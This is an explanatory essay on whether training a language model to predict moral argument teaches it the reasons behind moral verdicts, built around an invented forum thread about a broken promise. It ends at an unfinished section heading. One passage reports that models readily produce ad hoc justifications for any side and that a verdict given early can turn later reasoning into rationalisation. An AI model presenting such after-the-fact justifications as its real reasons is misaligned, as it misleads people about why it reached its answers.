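# Whether predicting moral discourse forces a model to learn the reasons behind moral verdicts

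## What do "predicting moral discourse" and "the reasons behind a verdict" mean?

Developers build large language models, the programs that produce text for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by having them predict enormous amounts of human writing, one small piece at a time. A good deal of that writing concerns right and wrong. People accuse, excuse, object and concede in novels, court judgments and comments under newspaper articles. Moral discourse is text of this sort, which argues about moral judgments rather than just stating them. A verdict is the judgment alone, such as "that was wrong."

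Researchers and philosophers disagree about what a model learns from such text. Some argue that a model couldn't predict arguments, objections and replies well without modelling the reasoning that generates them, so a good predictor has learned more than a store of human verdicts. Others think patterns among the words are enough to predict them. They disagree partly because "learning the reasons" can mean several things, some much easier to establish than others.

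### Predicting text

The model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Next-token prediction means training the model to put high probability on the token that does come next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how an algorithm responds to the model's mistakes by adjusting the strengths of the connections inside its network so that it does better. Developers do not write in rules, such as a rule about promises, by hand.

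Mistakes come in degrees, and the usual measure is surprise. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came, its surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. A token at probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a token at 1/8 costs three. Take the sentence "Breaking the promise was wrong." and some made-up probabilities:

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking | 1/1024 | 10 |
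| the | 1/4 | 2 |
| promise | 1/64 | 6 |
| was | 1/8 | 3 |
| wrong | 1/8 | 3 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is 25 bits over six tokens, or about 4.2 bits per token. This average is the prediction loss, which training lowers. If more training raises the model's probability for "wrong" to 1/2, the surprise at that token drops from three bits to one, and the loss for the sentence falls to about 3.8 bits per token. The model has learned more about what people write after "Breaking the promise was", but nobody has told it that breaking promises is wrong.

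These are the same bits that measure file size. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that anyone can turn a predictor into a program that compresses text without losing a letter, and that a lower loss means a smaller file. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that compressors built on language models need about 0.85 bits for each byte of Wikipedia text (a byte is roughly one letter of English), while the common compression program gzip needs 2.58. No predictor reaches zero loss on ordinary prose, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable from what came before.

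A model that has had only this training is a base model, and it continues whatever text it receives. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, gave a base model the opening of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants himself. In the model's continuation, David faces a dilemma, chooses his own ambition and writes a lukewarm reference. The model was producing a likely continuation of the story, not advising anyone or judging David.

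After training a model to predict text, developers train it further to make it an assistant. They reinforce answers that people prefer, or train the model on more documents. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has used chats in which the model advises people on ethical dilemmas, fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, and documents about its constitution, a long statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have.

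Text prediction may only partly explain why a current assistant argues well about a broken promise. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar thinks that models clearly pick up some deep moral understanding from next-token prediction, but he leaves open how much later training adds to that understanding and how much it draws out what was already there.

### A broken promise, with and without the argument

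Here is an invented thread on an advice forum. Ruth promised to help Pete move flat on Saturday. That morning someone offered her a concert ticket. She took it, and texted Pete an hour before the van was due.

Gwen writes that this was wrong, because Pete had turned down another friend's offer of help and was counting on Ruth. Colin objects that plans change, that nobody signs a contract over carrying boxes, and that the band hadn't played in the city for ten years. Gwen answers that Ruth could at least have found someone to take her place. Colin concedes that an hour's notice was shabby, but adds that nobody would blame Ruth if she had spent the morning in hospital with her mother. Gwen agrees, but says a concert is not as good a reason. Then Dale joins in and says that Ruth obviously never meant to come.

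A corpus (a body of training text) could instead describe the same events and give only verdicts on them. One line might be "Ruth promised to help Pete move and went to a concert instead: wrong." Another might be "Ruth promised to help Pete move and took her mother to hospital instead: not wrong," with a hundred thousand more lines in that style. The moral content the model has to predict is the verdict after the colon, and it can do well by learning which kinds of situation go with which verdict.

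In the thread, the verdict "wrong" is followed by "because" and something about Pete's situation. Colin's objection has to respond to what Gwen said. He then concedes the point about short notice but maintains that something more serious can override a promise. A model that predicts the thread has to predict all of this as well as the verdict. Whether it needs to follow the reasoning to do so is disputed.

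The contrast is idealised, because real training text mixes the two kinds. Some datasets, though, contain little beyond scenarios and verdicts. One is ETHICS, which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes as a set of more than 130,000 short scenarios covering justice, duty, virtue, utility and common-sense morality, used to test a model's grasp of basic human values. Tests often focus on verdicts too. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgments, and so may miss the quality of the moral reasoning.

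### Stated, operative and good reasons

A stated reason is the consideration a speaker offers for a verdict. Gwen's is that Pete was counting on Ruth. But suppose Ruth got married last year and didn't invite Gwen, and Gwen has since condemned everything Ruth does. Even if Pete had had six other helpers, Gwen would still have written "wrong" and given a different reason. Her operative reason, the consideration that led her to the verdict, would then be that Ruth didn't invite her. Her stated reason would be a rationalisation, which she made up after reaching the verdict and which did nothing to produce it.

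Even so, what Gwen wrote is a good reason. Pete had turned down other help, and that counts against leaving him with an hour's notice. A good reason is a consideration that counts for or against an act, whether or not anyone notices it. Perhaps Pete also has a bad back, which Ruth knew about, and he hurt it on the stairs that afternoon. This is still a good reason, even though nobody in the thread has heard about it, so no one stated it and it influenced no one's verdict.

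Dale's case is the reverse of Gwen's. He says Ruth never meant to come and condemns her for that reason, so his stated and operative reasons agree. But Ruth did mean to come until the ticket appeared, so his reason, though sincere, is false and therefore not a good one.

Philosophers have long made these distinctions, mostly about actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a reason in its favour. A corrupt minister might introduce it because her husband owns a low-sugar drinks company, which would explain her action without justifying it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard makes the point with a teenager who takes up smoking because it will freak out her parents. We can say that this is her reason without accepting that it is any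 reason to smoke.

Gibbard takes the phrase "operative reason" from T. M. Scanlon. In *Stage Setting*, Logins (2022) uses it for the consideration on which someone acts, from that person's own point of view. Logins then describes an employer who picks candidate A over an equally skilled candidate B. The employer thinks the reason is A's skills, but an unnoticed bias against B explains the choice. For language models, it is more useful to apply the phrase to what caused the verdict, because nobody knows whether a model has a point of view, but researchers can investigate which features of a case affected its verdict. In this sense, the employer's operative reason is whatever counted against B, even if the employer would sincerely deny it.

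A good reason need not be decisive. That the band hadn't played in the city for ten years counts in favour of going to the concert, but it counts for less than Pete's afternoon. Philosophers disagree about what makes a consideration count, and some think it depends on human attitudes. But distinguishing good reasons from the other two requires only the assumption that people can be wrong about what counts, as Dale was.

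### Testimony in compressed form

A chatbot asked whether Ruth did wrong will very likely say yes and give a sensible explanation. This report's question arises from the worry that the chatbot may be repeating, without insight, a compressed version of what people tend to write about cases like hers. Ignacio Cofone, a legal scholar at Oxford, told IBM Think, "What we are seeing is not moral reasoning."

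Passing on moral testimony has some value, since most people learned most of what they know about right and wrong from others, though philosophers still argue over how much that matters. But someone who only repeats verdicts cannot judge a case that nobody has ruled on, or notice when the people they learned from were mistaken. Developers hope models will do more than this, and Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) raises the prospect that Claude's understanding of ethics might eventually exceed that of the people who wrote the document. A system that could only repeat existing human judgments could not develop such an understanding.

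Knowing that a model compresses its training text doesn't settle whether it learns the reasons behind moral verdicts. Compression can produce a rule, as the shortest version of a times table is a rule for multiplying. Compressed testimony might likewise hold something close to the considerations that produced the verdicts, or it might be only a reduced record of the verdicts themselves.

### What "learning the reasons" can mean

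The weakest claim is that the model represents the reasons people give. This means it internally distinguishes a consideration that supports "Ruth did wrong" from a remark that merely tends to appear near it, and uses that distinction to predict what Gwen will write next. Marks and colleagues make a related claim when they write that predicting a forum discussion requires simulating the participants, including their goals and dispositions. The weakest claim could be fully true of a base model that has no opinion about Ruth, since the model would continue Colin's posts as readily as Gwen's.

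A stronger claim is that those reasons produce the model's own verdicts. It is hard to say which verdicts would count as a base model's own, but an assistant at least has a fairly stable character that answers questions. If the claim is true, the assistant's verdict on Ruth should soften when Pete has six other helpers or when the concert is changed to a hospital, but should stay the same when Saturday is changed to Sunday. Verdicts show reason-tracking when they change with the morally relevant features and not with other details.

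The strongest claim is that the model grasps why those considerations count. It would have to grasp how Pete's reliance on Ruth is connected to the wrong done to him, not just that reliance makes people's verdicts harsher. This is moral understanding, which requires more than knowing that an act is wrong.

Evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for the next. A model might predict Gwen's side of the thread very well while its own verdict on Ruth depends on the words "promised" and "instead", just as novelists can write convincing arguments for characters they despise. Lazar observes that current models easily generate ad hoc justifications for any side of a problem. This shows considerable command of the reasons people give, but it is little evidence of what determines the models' own answers. Tracking reasons doesn't establish understanding either, since a clerk following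 a good enough rulebook would also judge Ruth less harshly when her mother was ill, without needing to understand why the illness matters.

Failure to recognize a reason is more informative than success. A model that couldn't tell Gwen's reason from a random remark about Pete could hardly base its verdicts on that reason, let alone understand why it counts.

All three claims could be true of an assistant that still behaved badly when it had a task to finish. Lazar defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, and he points out that someone can be excellent at working out the right thing to do but disinclined to do it.

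### Rewarding and forcing

Training rewards a capacity when models that have it reach a lower loss than otherwise similar models that lack it, and forces a capacity when no model could reach that loss without it. Writers conflate the two. Marks and colleagues say that accurate prediction "requires" rich cognitive patterns. As their first example, they argue that a model needs to understand the method for multi-digit multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28.

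A large model could predict the product of a three-digit and a two-digit number without learning to multiply, because there are only 81,000 such products (900 × 90) and it could store every answer. Training on them would favor learning the method, which takes less room than 81,000 entries, but wouldn't force it. With pairs of twenty-digit numbers, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible products, too many for any network to store, so a model that reliably got new ones right would need a method of some kind. Whether prediction forces a model to learn a capacity therefore depends on how varied the text is, how low the loss has to go, and what easier ways of predicting it are available to a model of that size.

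Mathematics doesn't yet settle this for real systems. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) sets out close correspondences between prediction and compression, but they hold for idealised predictors and give no guarantees for actual large language models. Training may also never lead a model to follow Gwen's reasoning if doing so improves prediction very little across a corpus of mostly other material.

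If researchers found that the best predictors of moral argument all track the reasons behind verdicts, that would be good evidence that training rewards tracking reasons. To show that training forces a model to track them, researchers would have to rule out a model that predicts moral argument just as well without doing so.

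## Why would predicting arguments teach a model the reasoning behind them?

When Gwen told Colin that a concert is not as good a reason as a hospital visit, her words depended on what he had just said and on what she thought was wrong with it. The case for expecting a text predictor to learn moral reasoning starts from this kind of dependence. At full strength, it has three premises and a conclusion:

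1. Some process produces every text. For a moral argument, the process includes what happened, what the writers know and care about, and what they are replying to.
2. A model that captures how the process works can predict the text better than a model that misses it. Training favours whatever lowers the prediction loss, so training rewards modelling the process.
3. Reasoning is part of the process that produces moral argument. What people write next depends on which considerations they think support a verdict, which they think defeat it, and which they think are beside the point.
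4. Therefore, training a model to predict moral argument rewards modelling that reasoning.

The stronger claim that training forces a model to learn the reasoning also assumes that no simpler pattern would predict the text equally well, which critics deny.

The premise about reasoning assumes less than it may seem to. Gwen, whom Ruth didn't invite to her wedding, would have condemned Ruth whatever happened to Pete. But her post said that Pete had turned down other help, and Colin answered that point, though he may know nothing about the wedding. The support one claim gives another can shape the posts in a thread even when it had no part in producing the verdicts. So the argument could still hold even if people often reach their verdicts first and find reasons later. But it does require people to respond to each other's points, because a model would have much less to learn from a forum where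 they don't.

### Where the argument comes from

The best-known version of this argument is a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, reports it in his essay "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" (2023) as the claim that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes that cast the text as their shadow. Sutskever expanded on the point in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token." He then applied this to people, saying that next-token prediction was enough to deduce their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and the behavior these lead to.

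Yudkowsky argued that a system trained on human text can become more capable than the humans who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever made the page only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it, which is far harder. Similarly, anyone can make a mistake, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires knowing a lot about that person. On this view, Gwen's task is easier than the model's, because she only has to write what she thinks, while the model has to work that out from a few posts.

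Yudkowsky also thought it would be surprising if the models ended up thinking the way humans do, since predicting humans is a different task from being one. This complicates some uses of the argument. A detective can work out a blackmailer's reasoning without sharing it, and a model might similarly learn to anticipate moral reasoning through a process very different from the one people use. Nothing in the four steps implies that the model will use that reasoning to reach its own verdicts.

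The pseudonymous writer Janus had made a broader version of the argument a year earlier, in *Simulators* (2022). Janus wrote that if a model's loss on new text kept falling, in the limit the model would have to learn every pattern in language, including common-sense reasoning. Janus set aside whether existing methods could get near that limit.

Janus compares learning to predict text to discovering the laws of physics. With unlimited observations of every possible starting condition, an observer could record how often each outcome followed in an enormous table. But if the outcomes have regularities, a law can hold the same information in much less space, and Janus treats guessing the right law as equivalent to minimising predictive loss. In the moral case, the table would list every kind of broken promise in every circumstance, with the verdicts people gave. The law would be something like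 "someone who lets you off a promise can't then complain that you didn't keep it", which also covers promises nobody has written about yet.

*Simulators* also raises two problems for this picture. The text usually leaves out much of what determined its next words, just as the thread doesn't mention Gwen's missing invitation. And several different laws may predict the training text equally well but make different predictions about cases outside it. Both problems seem worse for ethics than for physics, because people often hide their motives, and philosophers have long constructed moral principles that give the same verdicts in nearly all ordinary cases but different verdicts in strange ones.

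### Loss as the length of a message

The link between prediction and compression helps explain why learning a rule would lower the loss. Suppose Gwen wants to send Colin the sentence "Breaking the promise was wrong." and both have a copy of the same language model. *Language Modeling Is Compression* describes how she could do this with a method called arithmetic coding. She divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. She keeps the slice for the token she wants, divides that slice among the possible second tokens, and continues until the sentence ends. With the made-up probabilities used earlier for this sentence, the last slice is 2⁻²⁵ wide. She then sends Colin a number inside that slice. Specifying the number takes about 25 bits, which matches the sentence's total surprise. Colin uses the same model to turn the number back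 into the sentence.

So the loss is the length of a message, which doesn't have to include what the model already captures. If the model assigns a high probability to a complaint ending once the victim has let the culprit off, Gwen needs very few bits to tell Colin that this complaint ended.

However, Colin also needs a copy of the model. *Language Modeling Is Compression* reports that Meta's Llama 2, a model with 7 billion adjustable connection strengths, shrank a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but including the model made the total about 14 times larger than the original text. The usual training loss doesn't count the model's size, so it doesn't directly favour a short rule over a long list of cases. A rule still has an advantage because a network has limited room and a list of old cases is little help with new text.

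There is experimental evidence that predictors learn to infer causes they can't see, at least in simple settings. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) generated sequences of 512 symbols from random tables. Each table gave the chance that any one of eight symbols would follow another. They trained a language model on these sequences but let it see only part of each table. To predict as well as possible, the model had to use the visible part and also estimate the hidden part from the symbols so far. Its final loss matched what a predictor would get by doing both. The program that generated the sequences had the whole table, so it never estimated anything. The model learned this skill, which the program lacked, because part of the table was hidden from it.

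Gwen's case is similar, according to the argument, because her reasons are hidden from the model but affect what she writes. Her reasons are much more complicated than a table for eight symbols, though. In another experiment by Finzi and colleagues, where the hidden part was hard to work out, the computation needed to reach the best loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits. Inferring a hidden cause can therefore improve prediction even when it would take more computation than any model could feasibly use.

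### An invented example: released from a promise

Suppose many threads on an advice forum are about a man who promised to drive a woman to the airport and didn't. In half of them, the complaint is that he broke his promise. In the other half, the complaint is about a separate harm, such as his reading her diary, and the promise is just part of the story. In every thread, the first few posters condemn him, and then someone objects, "but she had released him from the promise." The model has to predict whether the next poster reverses the verdict.

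Say that the objection reverses the verdict 95% of the time when the complaint was the broken promise, and 10% of the time when it was the separate harm. All these numbers are invented. If something happens with probability *p*, a predictor that knows this suffers an average surprise of −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits, which gives:

| What the model takes into account | Chance the verdict reverses | Average surprise (bits) |
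|---|---|---|
| The complaint was the broken promise | 95% | 0.29 |
| The complaint was the separate harm | 10% | 0.47 |
| Nothing about the complaint | 52.5% | 1.00 |

A model that ignores the complaint can do little better than guess at random, which gives a loss of about 1 bit per thread. Since the two complaints are equally common, a model that tracks the complaint averages 0.38 bits, or 0.62 bits less.

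Tracking the complaint lowers surprise on average, but it sometimes makes the prediction worse. When the complaint was the broken promise and the next poster reverses the verdict, the surprise is 0.07 bits for the model that tracks the complaint and 0.93 for the model that ignores it. One time in twenty, the poster keeps the verdict instead, and the surprise is 4.32 bits for the tracking model and 1.07 for the other. Training still favours tracking because the gains are much more common than the losses.

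The objection is worded the same way in every thread, so the model can't save the 0.62 bits by using the objection alone. It has to pick up something about how the objection bears on the complaint. A release from a promise answers the complaint that the promise was broken, but not the complaint about the diary. Much moral argument depends on this kind of relevance, so the example supports the conclusion that prediction rewards modelling the reasoning. It doesn't establish what a model would have to represent to save those bits, since a cruder cue to the type of complaint might work as well.

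A saving of 0.62 bits may also be too small to matter. In a 300-token thread, it comes to about 0.002 bits per token, and most training text isn't like these threads. If Gwen also had to send Colin the rule, and writing it down took 10,000 bits, it would take about 16,000 threads to save that many. But the rule may apply to more than promises. When a creditor forgives a debt, a patient consents to an operation, or a landlord waives the notice period, that answers one complaint but leaves others standing. A general representation of giving up a claim could save bits in all of these cases. The strength of the reward therefore depends a lot on how general the useful rules are, which can't be determined from made-up probabilities.

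### Reasons before verdicts, and after them

Some people give their reasons before concluding that Ruth was wrong, while others say she was wrong and then explain why. In one sense the order makes no difference to the predictor. In the invented threads, the complaint and the outcome together take 1.38 bits to encode in either order, ignoring everything else in the thread. If the complaint comes first, it takes 1 bit and the outcome then takes 0.38. If the outcome comes first, it takes 1 bit and the complaint then takes 0.38.

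Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, explain that this holds for any text. A predictor that had learned the true probabilities would have the same total loss reading forwards or backwards, but the surprise would fall in different places. They give the example of the 81 products of two single digits, such as 3 × 4 = 12. Reading forwards, the 3 and the 4 each carry about 3.2 bits of surprise, and the answer adds none because it follows from them. Reading backwards, the final 2 carries about 2.8 bits, the 1 carries 1.6, the 4 carries 2, and the 3 adds none. The total is 6.3 bits in both directions, but only the forward predictor has to multiply.

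*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) concludes from the same symmetry that training does not favor one direction of time over the other. That may be right for an ideal predictor, but real models predict text better forwards than backwards. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained identical models in each direction, and the backward model's loss was 0.76% higher for English and 2.65% higher for French. The gap grew when the models could use more text at once, which suggests that relations between distant words are involved.

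So the order of the reasons and the verdict can change what a limited model has to learn, even when the lowest possible loss is the same. When the reasons come first, the model has to get from "Pete had turned down other help, and she gave him an hour's notice" to a verdict, which resembles deriving it. When the verdict comes first, the model has to predict what someone who has already condemned Ruth would say next, which is more like justifying the verdict.

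The distinction also matters when a model writes its own answer, because it continues from what it has already written. If its answer opens with "Ruth was wrong because", the most likely continuation is a defence of that verdict, since people seldom reverse a verdict after writing "because". *Simulators* warns that asking for an answer too early could turn the rest of the process into rationalisation.

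An experiment with chess suggests that a model does not learn more from text that puts the reasons first. Finzi and colleagues trained models on a large collection of games, each recorded as its moves and the final position. Some models saw the moves first, which is the easier order because the moves determine the position. Others saw the position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. These models ended up with a higher loss, but after further training they did as well as the others at choosing the best move in chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. With little computing power, models learned about the same amount from either order, probably because they learned only surface statistics that both orders share.

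By analogy, predicting reasons from a verdict may teach a model much about what could support that verdict. The analogy is imperfect because the moves produced the final position, whereas a person's stated reasons may have played no part in their verdict. A model that works backwards from "Ruth was wrong" therefore learns what people say in support of such verdicts, which may not be why they reached them.

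Text that gives the reasons before the verdict can teach a model to reason from one to the other, even if the writer didn't reach the verdict that way. Finzi and colleagues quote Sutskever's 2019 example of a murder mystery. He said that if a model can predict the murderer's name when the book reveals it, it must have worked out who did it from the evidence. They point out that the author may have picked the murderer first and written the clues to fit. Gwen made up her mind about Ruth in much the same way. But if she sets out the facts about Pete before giving her verdict, the model still has to work out the verdict from those facts, even though she didn't.

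### A theorem about entailment

The closest thing to a mathematical proof of the argument concerns entailment, a much stricter relation than moral support. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "Pete hurt his back and his knee" entails "Pete hurt his back." Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) prove in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that, under certain assumptions, the probabilities of texts are enough to determine which sentences entail which.

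The argument begins with speakers who pick at random from all the sentences they believe. Someone who has just said that Pete hurt his back and his knee also believes that he hurt his back, so they are as likely to say this next as to repeat the first sentence. But some speakers who believe that Pete hurt his back and his knee don't believe that he lives alone, so "Pete lives alone" would follow the first sentence less often than a repetition would. For these speakers, *x* entails *y* exactly when saying *x* and then *y* is as likely as saying *x* twice, or *p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*).

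Nobody talks like that, so the main theorem has more realistic speakers, whom the paper calls Gricean after the philosopher Paul Grice. They prefer sentences that tell the listener more and that cost less effort to say. For them, *x* entails *y* exactly when

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*, then stop) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*, then stop).

In words, the odds of adding *y* rather than stopping are the same after *x* as after *y* itself. If *x* entails *y*, adding *y* tells the listener nothing new, just as repeating *y* would.

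The theorem assumes that the model has learned the probabilities perfectly. It also assumes that listeners take in everything the first time, so speakers never gain by repeating themselves. Finally, it assumes that people believe what they say, but not that what they say is true. So when the theorem is applied to moral claims, the proof doesn't depend on whether anything is really wrong.

Applying the test by counting sentences in a real corpus would be impractical. Merrill and colleagues estimated that four-word sentences would need about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 (a 2020 model from OpenAI) had, and ten-word sentences about 10¹⁷. The test worked better than chance in a tiny artificial language with seven possible utterances, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that it would work on real language models. It relies on the probability of saying the same sentence twice in a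 row, which is so rare that ordinary training does little to make a model's estimate of it accurate.

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using several large collections of sentence pairs labeled for entailment. The test worked, though in an unexpected way, and its scores separated entailing pairs from the rest well above chance but far from perfectly. On these collections, models that were better at predicting text also separated the pairs better, and one model tracked through training improved sharply at around a billion tokens. This is roughly what one would expect from the argument.

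The theorem implies that redundant sentences should be unlikely, but surprisingly, the models mostly rated entailed sentences as more likely to follow than others. Pairs whose entailment depended on "and" or "or" were an exception, and fitted the original theory better. The researchers then checked how often people write sentences that their previous five sentences already entail. They found at least one in 1,000, whereas Gricean speakers should produce well under one in 10,000. Many of these sentences were repetitions, and more than a third were summaries or conclusions. For example, one restaurant reviewer complained that the oysters were watery and tasted of salt rather than seawater, then added that they were fairly disappointing.

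The reviewer's last sentence is a verdict that follows its reasons, and moral arguments contain many such sentences. Merrill and colleagues suggest that people state conclusions they have already implied because a good explanation makes the conclusion easy to understand. They showed that this could reverse the test, but they regard the account as preliminary. It doesn't yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently, and the models might be misestimating some of the probabilities.

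### From entailment to moral support

The 2024 result is moderate evidence that predicting text rewards a model for capturing which statements entail which others. But a reason for a moral verdict rarely entails it. "Pete was counting on her" doesn't entail that Ruth did wrong, because she might have been at the hospital. New information can remove a reason's support for a verdict, but it can't undo an entailment. So neither equation can test whether a consideration supports a moral verdict. A suitable test would have to measure how far a reason shifts the chance of a verdict and which objections shift it back, as in the example of the released promise.

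Merrill and colleagues also prove a more general theorem in the 2022 paper, which may carry over better. It shows that an ideal model's probabilities determine any relation between the meanings of sentences, as long as any two candidate meanings would give some text different probabilities. Something similar seems plausible for moral support. Suppose people think either that a release ends only the complaint about the promise or that it ends every complaint against the man. In the second case, the objection would reverse the verdict about the diary far more than 10% of the time, so the two hypotheses predict different text on the forum. But the theorem doesn't provide a method for recovering the relation, or guarantee that any practical computation could recover it.

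Even an ideal predictor would learn only what people treat as support for a verdict. If everyone on the forum thought that a band's ten-year absence excused breaking any promise, the predictor would predict their arguments best by treating the absence as an excuse, whether or not it is one.

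## Could surface patterns in the text do the same job?

In the invented threads about the drive to the airport, a model could use a surface pattern to predict reversals as well as a model that grasps what a release from a promise does. Suppose the word "diary" appears in every thread about the separate harm and in none about the broken promise. The model could then store two probabilities for a reversal after "released him", 10% if the complaint contains "diary" and 95% if it doesn't. This saves the same 0.62 bits, although nothing in the model connects a release with a promise.

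The two entries are a surface regularity, a pattern among words that predicts text without representing what makes one claim support or defeat another. For two complaints and one objection, the sceptic is right that the low loss gives no evidence that the model learned anything about promises.

### What a table of cues costs

Real forums contain many more complaints and objections, and a table has to pair them all. With 200 kinds of complaint and 500 kinds of objection, it needs 100,000 entries. A rule could manage with 700 labels. Each complaint gets a label for the claim it rests on, such as his word or her privacy, each objection gets a label for the claim it removes, and the verdict reverses when the two match. Say that an entry or a label takes five bits to store, and that the rule itself takes 10,000 bits, as assumed earlier:

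| Complaints | Objections | Table entries | Cost of the table (bits) | Cost of the rule and labels (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10,015 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,350 |
| 200 | 500 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 13,500 |

The table is still smaller than the rule with 20 complaints and 50 objections, but in the largest case it is 37 times as large. One more complaint in that case would add 500 entries to the table but only one label to the rule.

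Something similar happens in real networks. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained small networks with a penalty on large connection strengths. Memorising more training examples required larger connection strengths, while a general method required the same strengths however many examples there were. Above a critical number of examples, the networks switched to the general method, sometimes long after they had fitted the training data perfectly. When the researchers trained such a network further on a dataset below the critical size, it went back to memorising.

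The table and the rule differ most on rare pairings. Suppose the forum has a million threads, and the most common 10,000 of the 100,000 pairings account for 90% of the threads. Each of these appears about 90 times, which is plenty for a table. The other 90,000 pairings share 100,000 threads, or about 1.1 each, so by chance roughly 30,000 of them never appear. The table has no entry for these, while the rule covers them as well as any others.

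But those 30,000 pairings make up only about 3% of new threads. If the table's loss is 0.62 bits higher on each of these threads, its average loss is about 0.02 bits per thread higher, or a little more counting pairings that appeared only once or twice in its data. So it would be hard to tell from the average loss which of the two a model had learned, even though the difference matters a great deal to anyone with an unusual case.

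### Swapping phrases that behave alike

A network that relied on word patterns wouldn't need a literal lookup table, because it could treat phrases alike when they have had the same effect. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define pattern matching this way in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. Suppose "she released him" and "she told him not to bother" have drawn the same replies to several complaints. A learner can then swap one phrase for the other in a complaint where it has seen only one of them. Pattern matching covers exactly the cases that such swaps connect to a training example.

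Chang and colleagues tested this on artificial tasks with no deeper rule to find. In one, a random table turned two symbols into a hidden value, and a second random table combined that value with a third symbol to give the answer. With 50 symbols, 5,000 examples were enough in principle for swaps to reach every test case built from familiar parts. But even with 10,000 examples, the models learned a case quickly only if many examples supported the swap. On cases that no swap could reach, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50. The number of examples needed for perfect accuracy grew at least as fast as the square of the number of symbols, and making the model about 20 times larger didn't change this.

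This supports the sceptic on rare combinations, but it also makes cues harder to distinguish from reasons. Inside the models that succeeded, pairs of symbols with the same hidden value formed tight clusters. By analogy, a learner that starts from word patterns might form an internal category of things that cancel a promise, defined by their role in an argument. That would come close to representing a reason in the weakest sense distinguished earlier. However, the category would not extend to a new kind of release that no example connected to the others.

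The models also struggled when one symbol affected the answer by two routes. They formed several context-dependent versions of the hidden value when one would have been enough. Moral arguments often have this structure. For example, Pete's bad back makes the boxes more dangerous for him to carry and Ruth's promise more important to him.

### What a limited learner spends effort on

In a reply to Yudkowsky's essay on prediction, AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit agrees that nothing caps a text predictor at human intelligence, but objects that we can infer little about what a model will learn from how hard perfect prediction is. A real learner has to divide limited resources among everything it predicts, so it does best to put effort where it will improve its predictions. The difficulty of predicting winning lottery numbers, for example, is little evidence of the abilities of people who try.

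Another commenter in the same discussion imagines a game of rock paper scissors in which players see the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which might be harder than proving a famous theorem. But if a trained system wins a third of its games, it does no better than random play, and we learn nothing interesting about it from the difficulty of perfect play.

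If Gwen has already condemned Ruth twice, a limited model can use that pattern to get most of the predictive accuracy available for Gwen's next post, although a perfect prediction might require working out that Ruth left Gwen off the wedding list.

Kulveit's point can also favour learning the reasoning over learning cues. He separates random errors, which are hardly worth predicting, from systematic ones, and suggests that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that produced it. If Colin always thinks that the lack of a contract excuses people, working through his argument may take less effort than storing his opinion on every case. A limited learner uses whichever method takes the fewest resources, so the answer depends on resource requirements like those in the table above.

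### Thinking in order to predict, or by predicting

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a different question about the same essay: whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or through the predicted words themselves. He suggests comparing the model's answers when it is asked to predict the outcome of a news story directly with its answers when it is asked to predict a person thinking step by step about what will happen next. If the second request gets better answers, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people write down, and those steps lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do when people take them.

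Christiano thinks each approach is better in some ways, since models also have a lot of tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack. He expects that, in the limit, a model would have almost no use for copying human steps. But he expects AI to transform the world well before that limit, so he thinks the question is empirical for the systems that matter.

A model asked whether the next poster in the airport threads will reverse the verdict could answer at once, perhaps from the word "diary". Or it could first write what a careful poster would say, that the complaint is about the diary, that releasing him from the promise doesn't address it, and that the verdict therefore stands. Word patterns might be enough to produce each of these short steps, yet together the steps amount to an argument. So the sceptic could be right about how the model produces each word but still underestimate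 what it can do over a page. Moral discourse would then matter mainly because it contains steps to copy, which a corpus of bare verdicts does not.

### An argument test that a model passed on word cues

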